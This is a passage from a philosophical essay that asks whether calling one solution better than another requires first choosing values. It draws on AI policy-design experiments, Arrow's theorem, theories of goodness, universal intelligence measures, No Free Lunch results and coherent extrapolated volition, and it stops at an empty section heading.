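The richest person's income cancels out, so this score gives the poorest person a weight of 2, the middle one a weight of 1 and the richest a weight of 0, even though it sounds like a neutral balance between two good things. With four workers, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0.

By this score, policy A gets 40, B gets 80, C gets 75 and D gets 80, so B and D tie. A policy that gave the three people 10, 20 and 20 would score 40, the same as A, although A makes nobody worse off and gives the richest person 70 more. In the simulation, the planner can't destroy the richest worker's coins, and keeping that worker building raises the score because the others benefit from the taxes and the trade. But the richest worker's own gain adds nothing to the score. The score also leaves out effort,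 so a society whose members worked themselves to exhaustion for a few more coins would score higher.

The alternative objective does count effort. Zheng and colleagues call it utilitarian, but classical utilitarianism counts everyone's wellbeing equally, while they weight each worker by the inverse of income, so someone with 20 coins counts five times as much as someone with 100. The researchers say their weights express a concern for low incomes, and someone who doesn't share that concern could use different weights.

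The choice of objective also affected how the human-designed taxes ranked, although the taxes themselves stayed the same. The Saez formula always beat the simplified US tax on the weighted average of wellbeing, but the US tax often beat the Saez formula on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers.

The simulation also leaves out much of real life. The workers can't hide income from the planner or move abroad, and the government returns the revenue to them instead of spending it on schools or hospitals. The researchers roughly matched the spread of incomes to that of the United States in 2018, but they say nobody should apply the results to a real economy.

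Zheng and colleagues reported that their AI planner beat the Saez formula by 16% in simulation, measured by equality times productivity. They also tested one learned tax on people, who earned real money in a version of the game. The two taxes then did about equally well on this measure, though the AI's tax did better on the weighted average of wellbeing. The learned tax was therefore workable for humans, but it lost most of its advantage on the main objective.

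Some of the planner's taxes would also be hard to pass. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, point out that marginal rates in the original study exceeded 50% at every income and reached 80% for low earners. They call this regressive and doubt that voters would accept it. High marginal rates don't necessarily make low earners poorer, because everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. Under a flat 50% tax in a country with an average income of 60, someone who earns 20 pays 10 and gets back 30. But that person would keep only half of any extra earnings, which many people would object to.

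Researchers have also used the AI Economist to study lockdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic. Tacchetti and colleagues report that it identified a policy predicted to minimise deaths without too large a fall in employment. Someone has to decide how many job losses are acceptable for each death prevented, and that number can't be derived from epidemiology. Another follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), describes its work as a proof of concept and does not endorse using the learned policies for policymaking.

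### Letting players vote

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried to avoid having researchers choose the objective. They trained a system at DeepMind to find the rule for sharing money that most people would vote for.

In their investment game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One gets 10, and the other three all get the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player puts some coins into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. The researchers compared the AI's rule with three others that correspond to familiar political principles:

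- strict egalitarian, where everyone gets an equal share;
- libertarian, where everyone gets back their own contribution plus 60%;
- liberal egalitarian, where shares depend on what fraction of their coins people put in.

Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others each put in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
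|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a drawback. With equal shares, a player who puts in one more coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, so people are tempted to let others contribute. In the experiments, contributions under this rule fell over time. The libertarian rule removes this temptation but preserves the rich player's lead. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in this example gets back less than the 5 coins he put in. When this rule was tested with unequal players, the poorer ones quickly learned to contribute more, but the rich player did not.

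The researchers trained their system in four steps.

1. They used data from about 4,000 earlier participants to train neural networks that imitated how people play.
2. They gave these virtual players a way of voting. Each was more likely to vote for a rule that paid it more relative to the coins it had started with, because this best predicted how people voted.
3. They trained the system to win as many virtual votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had done best in simulated elections among the human-designed rules.
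4. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money.

The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule and 60.8% against the libertarian one. Against the liberal egalitarian rule it won only 54.5%, or 53.8% if one adds up the paper's breakdown of the votes. This narrow lead came mainly from games where players were equal or fairly equal. In the two most unequal versions, the AI's rule got 47.4%, too close to half to show that people preferred either rule.

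Its rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. Koster and colleagues say that the rule combines ideas from across the political spectrum and fits no single philosophy of justice. It is simple enough for people to understand easily, partly because the researchers gave the system no memory of earlier rounds.

Training on human behaviour seems to have mattered. The researchers trained another system on virtual players that learned to maximise their own return. When the players were unequal, it gave most of the money to the poorer three, who had most of the votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on imitations of humans.

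The AI's rule also beat human referees. The researchers trained 61 former players for the role and paid them £2 for every vote they won, but 63.3% of players preferred the AI's rule. Unlike the AI, the referees could take earlier rounds into account, but they had practised on only a few games, while the AI had trained on about ten million.

Koster and colleagues say their method relieves researchers of having to choose an objective for each problem. This is partly true, since they didn't have to decide how much equality was worth, but winning a vote is itself one standard among several. When they asked people about the rules, the best predictor of a person's vote was which rule that person thought would make them better off. Answers about fairness also predicted votes, but less well. A rule that wins such votes may be good for most players without being the fairest or producing the most money.

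A majority can vote for a policy that gives two people slightly more and a third much less. In the first example, if all three people vote for whatever gives them more, D beats A and B by two votes to one, and beats C unanimously. But a policy E that gave them 23, 37 and 20 would beat D by two to one, because two people would gain one coin each, although the third would lose 32. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, the "tyranny of the majority", and suggest adding protections for minorities to the system's objective, but someone would have to choose those protections.

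HCMD-zero, a later method from Tacchetti and colleagues, starts from a random rule for the same game. People vote between two versions of the rule, a system trains on simulations of those people to produce a more popular one, and new people vote on that. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong rules designed by humans. The researchers no longer had to supply rival rules for the system to train against, but they still had to decide whose votes to collect and how to combine them.

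### Arrow's theorem

Votes can also fail to produce a ranking. If a policy F gives the three people 24, 10 and 25, persons 1 and 3 prefer F to E, and persons 2 and 3 prefer D to F. A majority still prefers E to D, so whichever of the three the country adopts, a majority would rather have another.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this isn't just a quirk of majority voting. His theorem, which he set out in a 1951 book, concerns rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. In its usual modern form it lists five conditions that such a rule should meet:

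1. It works for any rankings that people might have.
2. It always produces a complete and consistent ranking. If the group ranks D above F and F above E, it ranks D above E.
3. If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
4. Whether the group ranks one option above another depends only on how people rank those two.
5. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group always follows whatever everybody else wants.

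The theorem says that no rule for two or more people (and any finite number) can meet all five conditions.

Majority voting between pairs of options fails the second condition, as D, E and F show. A points system avoids such cycles but fails the fourth. Suppose three voters prefer a library to a swimming pool and two prefer the pool. With one point for a first place, the library wins by 3 to 2. The council then adds a park as a third option. The first three voters rank it last, and the other two rank it between the pool and the library. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the pool beats the library by 7 to 6, even though no voter has changed their preference between the two.

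Arrow's proof covers every possible rule, including ones nobody has thought of. A superintelligence therefore couldn't find a rule that meets all five conditions, just as it couldn't find an even number and an odd number whose sum is even. It could help people see which conditions each rule violates, but they would still have to decide which condition matters least.

The theorem doesn't rule out reasonable group decisions. With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions if a tied vote counts as a tie. With more options, majority voting produces a cycle only for some sets of rankings. It ranks A, B, C and D consistently, in the order D, C, B, A. Koster and colleagues found no cycles in the simulated elections they used to choose their system's training rival.

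The theorem also doesn't rule out welfare functions such as the sum, the smallest income or the product, because these use more information than rankings. The rankings show that person 3 prefers A to D, but not that he would lose 38 coins in a change from A to D or that person 1 would gain 12. Anyone who uses these amounts to choose between A and D has to compare one person's gain with another's loss, and rankings don't provide a way to do that.

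### Drafting statements people can share

Arrow's theorem takes people's rankings as given, but in politics people also argue, change their minds and write compromises. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a system that drafts such compromises. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, known for his theory of how people reach understanding through discussion.

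*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains that the system uses two language models. One drafts statements for a group from what its members have written, and the other predicts how far they would endorse each draft. The members criticise the result and the system revises it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the researchers tested the system in April and May 2023 with a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents. Slightly more than 56% preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's.

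A statement that everyone endorses may not settle what to do. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the system's aim as common ground, meaning claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. The three people in the example might all endorse the statement that nobody should be too poor and that work should pay, but still disagree about whether this meant B or D. A system that maximises endorsement may even favour vague statements, since a precise one gives people more to object to.

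Other critics question the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that maximising consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be organised towards consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández's argument that the system's target, its training data and its way of combining opinions each build in a particular view of what deliberation is for. This seems right. *Habermolt* (2026) mentions Pol.is, a system that shows where people disagree by grouping them according to how they vote on each other's statements. Someone might prefer Pol.is for helping a country understand its divisions, but the Habermas Machine for producing a joint declaration quickly.

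People can also agree because they are all misinformed. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform participants and is meant for people who already know about the issue. Some people may also not want to use it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

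The Habermas Machine can process far more opinions than a human mediator could, but participants still have to read the drafts, write their criticisms and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* therefore proposes that each person send an AI representative to deliberate for them. People would still have to read the compromise their representative made to be sure they could accept it, which would take some of the time the representative was supposed to save.

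## Whether calling a solution better presupposes a choice of values

Koster and colleagues let players vote on rules so that researchers wouldn't have to choose an objective, but the researchers still chose to go by votes. Cases like this suggest the general thesis that nobody can call one solution better than another without first choosing what to value. This thesis combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

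1. The comparison needs a standard. Without one, "better" is incomplete, much as "30 degrees" is incomplete until someone adds Celsius or Fahrenheit.
2. The standard has to come first in time, so people must settle it before they see the solution.
3. People choose the standard. They can't find it out.

Calling a solution better requires a standard, but the standard can be supplied later, just as someone who has written down "30 degrees" can add the scale afterward. Nobody has to choose the standard, either. Physiologists found out that a kidney that clears waste from the blood is better than one that doesn't by learning what kidneys do.

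### Good of a kind and good in a way

The philosopher Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), distinguished two ways adjectives work. "That is a red car" splits into "that is a car" and "that is red". One person could see from a distance that the thing is red, a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes could see that it is a car, and together they would know that it is a red car. They couldn't learn that it is a good car this way, because nobody can tell that a thing is good without knowing what sort of thing it is. "Big" works like "good", since a big flea isn't a big animal. Geach concluded that a thing can't be just good or bad, but only a good or bad thing of some kind.

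Geach didn't think this made goodness a matter of taste. He compared "good" to "the square of". No single multiplier gives the square of every number, but each number has a definite square. Likewise, no one description fits all good things, but anyone who knows what a hygrometer is for knows what a good one does. Someone who doesn't care about cricket can still explain what makes a good batting wicket. On his view, a comparison needs a standard, but the noun often supplies it, and in those cases nobody has to choose one.

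"Solution" seems a useful noun for this purpose, because every solution is a solution to some problem. But the standard that comes with one noun doesn't carry over to another. Geach pointed out that a chess move is a human act, but a good chess move need not be a good human act, and that calling someone a good burglar doesn't commend him. Similarly, a correct method for breaking into a computer may be a terrible thing to have.

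To judge worth, we would need a noun that covers the whole situation. Geach thought that "event" and "thing" were too empty to provide any standard. He considered it senseless to ask whether Julius Caesar's murder was a good or bad event. The murder was bad for Caesar as a living creature but good for him as someone who hoped that people would worship him as a god, and his killers may have acted well or badly. Geach thought that "human act" did provide a standard, which matters to everybody because everybody has to choose how to act, but he admitted that this standard is much harder to work out.

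Judith Jarvis Thomson, who developed Geach's argument, gives an example from sport in *Goodness and Advice*, lectures from 1999. One team wins the football final, and its fan says "That's good" while the other team's fan says "That's bad". Thomson asks how anyone could settle which of them is right. Perhaps a win is good only because of its effects, but then some of those effects must be good in themselves. In another of her examples, Alfred shoots at Bertha and misses. Bertha's survival seems to be such an effect, until we learn that she was trying to murder Alfred and now succeeds. Her survival was good for her and bad for him, and it isn't clear what more would make it "just plain good".

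According to Lenman's *Thomson on goodness* (2018), Thomson holds that a thing can be good at something or good in some respect, but not good without qualification. She lists some of these ways of being good in *On Some Ways in Which a Thing Can Be Good*. One is what she calls activity goodness, as when a good dancer is good at dancing or a good carpenter is good at carpentry.

The philosopher Ruth Chang holds, in the introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), that one thing can be better than another only with respect to some value, which she calls the covering value. Similarly, a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't simply be greater. A covering value may include several narrower ones. A university that compares two philosophers by their talent might look at originality and clarity, and its idea of talent must then determine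 how much originality makes up for a lack of clarity. Mathematicians who rank the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis differently may have different covering values in mind.

### Whether some things are simply good

G. E. Moore is the classic defender of plain goodness. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he asks us to imagine two worlds that nobody ever sees, one as beautiful as we can make it and the other a heap of filth. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. If he was right, something can be better without being better for anyone or for any purpose.

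Chang could reply that the beautiful world is better with respect to beauty. Moore made the stronger claim that the extra beauty made the world better without qualification. He held that goodness is a simple property that we can recognise but not define, and that it isn't a natural property like redness or sweetness. Geach objected that nobody had ever explained clearly what a "non-natural" property is. Many people also have no firm opinion about worlds that nobody will see.

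A case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives Moore's side firmer support. Suppose a country uses up its resources. Over the centuries this affects who meets whom and when they have children, until everyone alive is someone who would not have existed if the country had conserved them. Their lives are worth living, but worse than the lives other people would have had under conservation. The policy isn't worse for any of them, because without it they would never have been born. Most people still think it is the worse policy, so "better" can't always mean "better for somebody". However, we can say that the policy is worse with respect to how well people live, whoever they turn out to be, so the case doesn't show that it is worse without qualification.

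Geach and Thomson were mainly attacking consequentialism, the view that what we ought to do depends on which outcome is best. Almotahari and Hosein (2014) explain in *Is anything just plain good?* that, on Geach and Thomson's argument, consequentialism can't be stated, because stating it requires a "good" that isn't tied to a kind. A natural reply is that English grammar can't settle what is valuable. Besides, "state of affairs" is a noun too, so a follower of Moore can say that some states of affairs are better than others. This seems a fair answer to the argument from grammar, but it doesn't help the two football fans.

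Even if Moore is right, comparisons still need a standard, which would be absolute goodness. His view conflicts with the claim that people choose the standard, since he thought goodness was something people could recognise and that it didn't depend on what anyone prefers.

### Adding up performance everywhere

Perhaps we could at least rank the machines themselves without choosing anything, by adding up how well each one does at everything. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter attempted this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it as

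$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives each possible next action a probability.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess could be an environment that pays a reward for winning.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
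- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine. The reference machine is in effect a programming language.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score.

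There are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same weight is mathematically impossible. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives these four numbers for $k$ from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. We expect 10 because "add 2" is simpler. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

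One of Legg and Hutter's examples shows why the weights matter. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Whoever says yes gets the note. After a few rounds, an intelligent player always says yes, but the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player might miss the pattern, say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the more intelligent answer, because it was more likely to work. If we gave enough weight to games like this, the less intelligent player would score higher.

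The choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking too. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent 1 has an expected reward of 0.2 in the maze and 1 in the card game, while agent 2 has 0.6 and 0.1. If the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the card game 5, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and agent 2 wins by 0.078 to 0.056. In a programming language with a ready-made command for shuffling cards, the card game might take 3 bits and the maze 5. Agent 1 then wins by 0.131 to 0.031.

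Because the lengths are exponents, a change of 10 bits in a length changes its weight by a factor of 1,024. The choice of reference machine can therefore matter more than Legg and Hutter thought. They expected it to make little difference because switching machines changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits.

Hutter himself later helped show how serious this is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score for whatever weights its designer gives it. They scored agents from 0 to 1 and constructed weights that make AIXI perform very badly, as follows.

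1. They look up AIXI's first action.
2. They describe an environment in which that action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever, and any other action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever.
3. They give this environment a weight of 0.99 and share out the remaining 0.01 among all environments in the old proportions.

AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. A similar construction lets any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, score as close to the maximum as we like. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

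They also call the reference machines behind these results unnatural and hope someone will find a natural one, though an earlier attempt failed. Another idea is to allow only machines that are easy to translate into some ordinary machine, but then someone has to choose the ordinary machine.

Judging an agent by a world that punishes one harmless move forever seems silly, but to dismiss that world we need a view about which environments an agent is likely to meet or which ones matter. How likely an agent is to meet an environment is mostly a question of fact. So a ranking can depend on how we weight environments without depending on anyone's values.

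Legg and Hutter discuss another case in which the judgment clearly does depend on values. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the explorer has 36, but the explorer overtakes it after round 640. The agents' behaviour is the same whichever we prefer, and Legg and Hutter say that which one is better depends on how much we value early rewards compared with later ones.

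### No free lunch

A similar result holds for search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search methods perform equally well on average over all possible objective functions. Their proof counts each point a method checks only once, and it covers any way of scoring the method by the values it has found.

The smallest interesting case has two points, $a$ and $b$, each with a value of 0 or 1, so there are four possible objective functions. One method checks $a$ first and the other checks $b$ first. The goal of both is to find a 1.

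| Function | Value at $a$ | Value at $b$ | First value found, starting at $a$ | First value found, starting at $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Starting at $b$ is better for function 2 and worse for function 3, so the two methods tie on average. A longer search doesn't change this, because over the four functions each method finds the sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11 once. A method designed to move towards high values therefore does no better, over all functions, than one designed to move towards low ones.

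The tie disappears if some problems are more likely than others. Suppose function 2 comes up 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. Starting at $b$ then finds a 1 on the first look 80% of the time, compared with 20% for starting at $a$. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that a method's performance generally depends on how well it fits the probabilities of the problems it will face.

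*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) mentions the basic objection that most of these functions are unnatural and would never come up in practice. Igel and Toussaint make this more exact in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. When the functions in a set are equally likely, all methods tie only if the set is closed under shuffling, which means that swapping a function's values among the points always gives a function in the set. Functions 2 and 3 together meet this condition, but functions 1, 2 and 4 don't. Such sets become rare as the number of points grows. With two points, 7 of the 15 possible sets are closed, but with four points only 31 of 65,535 are. Igel and Toussaint add that the classes of problems people care about in practice are unlikely to be closed.

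Wolpert agrees that nobody should believe that all functions are equally likely, but he argues that saying the real world is different doesn't yet give a reason to prefer any particular method. He imagines two scientists. One picks whichever learning method has been best at predicting data it hadn't seen, and the other picks the worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, both do equally well. We would still prefer the first scientist because we assume that past success predicts future success in our world, but Wolpert says that no one has managed to express this assumption mathematically.

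No machine, however intelligent, can be the best searcher for every possible problem. A machine may still be much better than any human at the problems our world presents, regardless of what we value. But deciding what it should search for requires a choice of values.

### Evidence and theories

Even deciding whether a claim is correct can involve values, as the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

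Suppose it costs $C$ to accept the hypothesis if it is false, and $D$ to reject it if it is true. If the probability that it is true is $p$, accepting it costs $(1-p)C$ on average and rejecting it costs $pD$. Accepting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C}{C + D}.$$

If selling faulty buckles is three times as bad as scrapping good ones, we should accept the batch when the probability that it is good is above 75%. If poisoning patients is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe drug, the probability that the drug is safe must be at least 99.9%. A probability of 90% is enough for the buckles but not for the drug.

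Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do with them. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted that 90% is the right figure. Jeffrey's answer still seems helpful for machines, because a machine that reports a 90% chance that a drug is safe, rather than just "safe", lets other people decide whether the risk is acceptable. But someone still has to decide how much testing is enough before anybody relies on the 90%.

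Thomas Kuhn's 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as values scientists use to choose between theories. These values can conflict, as they did when astronomers compared Copernicus's sun-centred system with Ptolemy's earth-centred one. Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler revised it more than sixty years later. Ptolemy's fitted the physics of the time, which relied on the earth being at the centre to explain why stones fall. Copernicus's was simpler in one way, because it needed fewer circles to explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, but calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system.

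Kuhn concluded that two scientists can accept all five values and still choose different theories, because they weigh or interpret the values differently. He thought this disagreement was useful, because if everyone followed the same rule, nobody would work on a new theory until it had outperformed the old one, and it would never get the chance to improve.

Someone might object that scientists want only the truth, and that simplicity and the rest are signs of it. The right weights would then be a matter of fact, and a machine might be able to work them out from a long record of theories that succeeded or failed. The objection may hold for accuracy and consistency. It is less plausible for scope, since a narrow theory can be just as true as a broad one, and people prefer to have more explained.

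### Comparing with little agreement

People often agree that one option is better even when they have few standards in common. If one option dominates another, they don't need to weigh one criterion against another. The short version of the Riemann proof dominated the original. Someone who thought a proof should be as long as possible would disagree, but nobody in that dispute held that view.

Dominance still requires agreement about which standards count, and it becomes rarer as standards are added. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, notes that even someone shopping for an ordinary product may care about safety, beauty, price, reliability, bulk and much else, and imagines a list of 24 criteria. If scores on different criteria were independent and never tied, one of two products would dominate the other in one case in four with three criteria, but in only about one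 in 8.4 million with 24. Scores on real criteria often rise together, which makes dominance more common than this, but it is still unlikely when the list is long.

If we include every possible standard, no solution dominates any other. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over all the environments that a computer can simulate. For agent X to dominate agent Y, the two must act differently at some point. But then we can describe an environment that leads them to that point, rewards Y's action forever and never again rewards an agent that acts otherwise. Y does better there, so X doesn't dominate it. Dominance is therefore useful only when people have excluded most conceivable standards.

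The economist Amartya Sen has shown how to make more comparisons than dominance allows without full agreement on values. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009) he argues that we don't need a complete theory of the ideal society to see that one arrangement is more just than another. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help us compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and McKinley. Sen also describes three children who quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. Each claim rests on a serious principle, and Sen doubts that impartial people would all choose the same child. Yet all three principles would count against giving the flute to a rich child who can't play and didn't make it.

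In his earlier work Sen described rankings of this kind mathematically. Let $W$ be the set of all the weights that seem reasonable to somebody. Option $x$ ranks above option $y$ if

$$\sum_i w_i x_i > \sum_i w_i y_i \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in } W,$$

where $x_i$ is the score of option $x$ on criterion $i$. If $W$ contains a single set of weights, everything has a rank. If it contains every possible set of positive weights, only dominance remains. Most real disagreements are somewhere in between. Detector A in the earlier example beats detector B whenever sensitivity has more than half the weight, so three astronomers who give it 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9 can agree on A and never discuss the matter again.

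Such a ranking leaves some options unranked against each other, but people can still choose. Sen mentions Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't decide which was better. It could have chosen either one, since neither was worse than any other option. People who consult a machine therefore don't need a complete set of values beforehand, but they do need enough agreement to rule out some weights. If the remaining weights still give conflicting rankings in an important decision, Sen's method can't settle it.

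### Options on a par

Even a standard everyone agrees on may also fail to rank two solutions. Suppose a machine designs two concert halls, one with a warm sound that suits orchestras and the other with a clear sound that suits string quartets, and neither seems better as a place to hear music. Nor do they seem exactly equal. If they were, a slight improvement to the warm hall, such as quieter ventilation, would make it better than the clear one, and it doesn't seem to.

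One explanation is that they can't be compared. Chang argues against this in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), with an example about creativity. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor whom she calls Talentlessi. We can imagine a series of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. It would be strange if one small step made a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, though neither was more creative and they weren't equal. Chang says they are on a par, which she counts as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

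The philosopher John Broome thinks such cases are vague because "better place to hear music" has no precise boundary, just as no exact number of hairs marks the point at which a man stops being bald. Chang's argument from small steps is open to a similar worry, because small steps also seem to lead from a bald man to a hairy one without crossing a line. Some people would say that one hall is better and we don't know which. These explanations are hard to decide between because people would hesitate over the two halls whichever one is correct.

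The difference matters more if a machine gives each hall a score. If the halls are on a par, a result of 84.1 to 83.9 implies a precise ranking that doesn't exist. Stating values more carefully in advance couldn't remove the problem. Chang thinks that people who face options on a par can commit to one and so give themselves a new reason for it. If that is right, people do sometimes choose a value, but only after comparing the options.

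### Solutions that change the people who judge them

A solution can also change what people value. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses the decision to have a child. Someone who has never had a child doesn't know what it is like, and having one may change what they care about most. Paul argues that people therefore can't make this decision in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much they would value it.

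Suppose a machine invents an implant that lets people sense magnetic fields. Before getting it, a woman rates life with it at 3 and life without it at 5. Afterwards, she would rate life with it at 8 and life without it at 5. The implant is worse by her present values and better by her future ones, and we can't choose between the two sets of values just by applying either of them. She could ask people who already have the implant how they feel about it. Paul replies that relying on other people's reports means giving up on deciding from one's own point of view, and suggests that people ask instead whether they want to find out who they would become. That question may suit a single adult, but it is harder to apply to a government deciding for everybody.

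Later values are not more trustworthy just because they come later. People who took a drug that made them content with anything would fully approve of it afterward. Education also changes people's values, and most are glad of it. To distinguish the two, we need some standard for judging changes in values, such as whether people still notice when things go badly for them.

### What remains of the thesis

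All of these comparisons still need a standard. Dominance uses a list of criteria, Sen's rankings use a range of weights, and people whom a solution has changed judge it by their new values. But the standard may be incomplete, and people may not be able to say what it is. Heylighen argues that most of our values are implicit, so we rely on them without being aware of it. He mentions King Midas, who already valued eating when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, but didn't account for it in his wish.

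This is also why people don't always have to choose a standard before they see the solutions it will judge. They often learn what they want by seeing what they could have. Andler and Khamassi add that an artificial general intelligence would need some capacity to set its own goals, which people usually regard as necessary for identifying new problems. If a machine posed a problem nobody had thought of, no one could have decided beforehand what would count as a good answer.

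In practice, though, an automatic search needs an objective function before it starts. People can revise it between runs, as Sims did with his falling towers, but not if the machine acts on its first answer. We also have good reason to settle on a standard early even when nothing forces us to. Medical researchers register which outcome a trial will measure so that they can't look through the results afterwards for something that improved. Similarly, people who let a persuasive machine explain its solution before they have decided what they want may choose a standard to fit that solution.

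People seem to choose the standard for judging a solution in some cases but not in others. They made up the rules of Go, for example, but nobody decided what kidneys are for. Whether people choose the standard for judging a law or a new technology depends on whether moral realism is true. Someone who thinks the right standard already exists could ask a superintelligence to find it, but someone who thinks people have to choose one could only ask for help choosing.

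## Asking a superintelligence which values are right

Some writers would also let the machine choose the standard. If a superintelligence is better than people at mathematics and medicine, it may also be better at ethics, on which philosophers still disagree after more than two thousand years. Designers could then tell it to work out what is good and act on that, instead of specifying its values themselves.

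### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is to have B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

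A superintelligence would extrapolate everybody's volition in this way and act on what the results had in common. It would estimate what people would want if:

1. they knew more, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes;
2. they thought faster, and so noticed better ways to get what they were after;
3. they were more like the people they wish they were, so that if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also wishes he hated nobody, the murder doesn't count as part of his volition;
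4. they had grown up further together, and so had influenced each other instead of thinking alone.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, proposes that the system act only to the extent that most people, extrapolated in this way, would want the same things. For instance, nearly all of them might want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about much else.

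Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of people might lose to a firm, clear one of 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to be more reluctant to act on a wish the harder it would be to explain to the people who supposedly had it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could understand. He would have the system stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but not urge them to eat more. The system could therefore block a plan because of values people can't understand much more easily than it could start one.

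Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky made these rules optional because he didn't want the programmers' first attempt to be hard to replace. The extrapolation is only meant as a starting point. The system would work out what people would want a superintelligence to do, which might be to rewrite the procedure, build something quite different, or shut down.

### What the designers still choose

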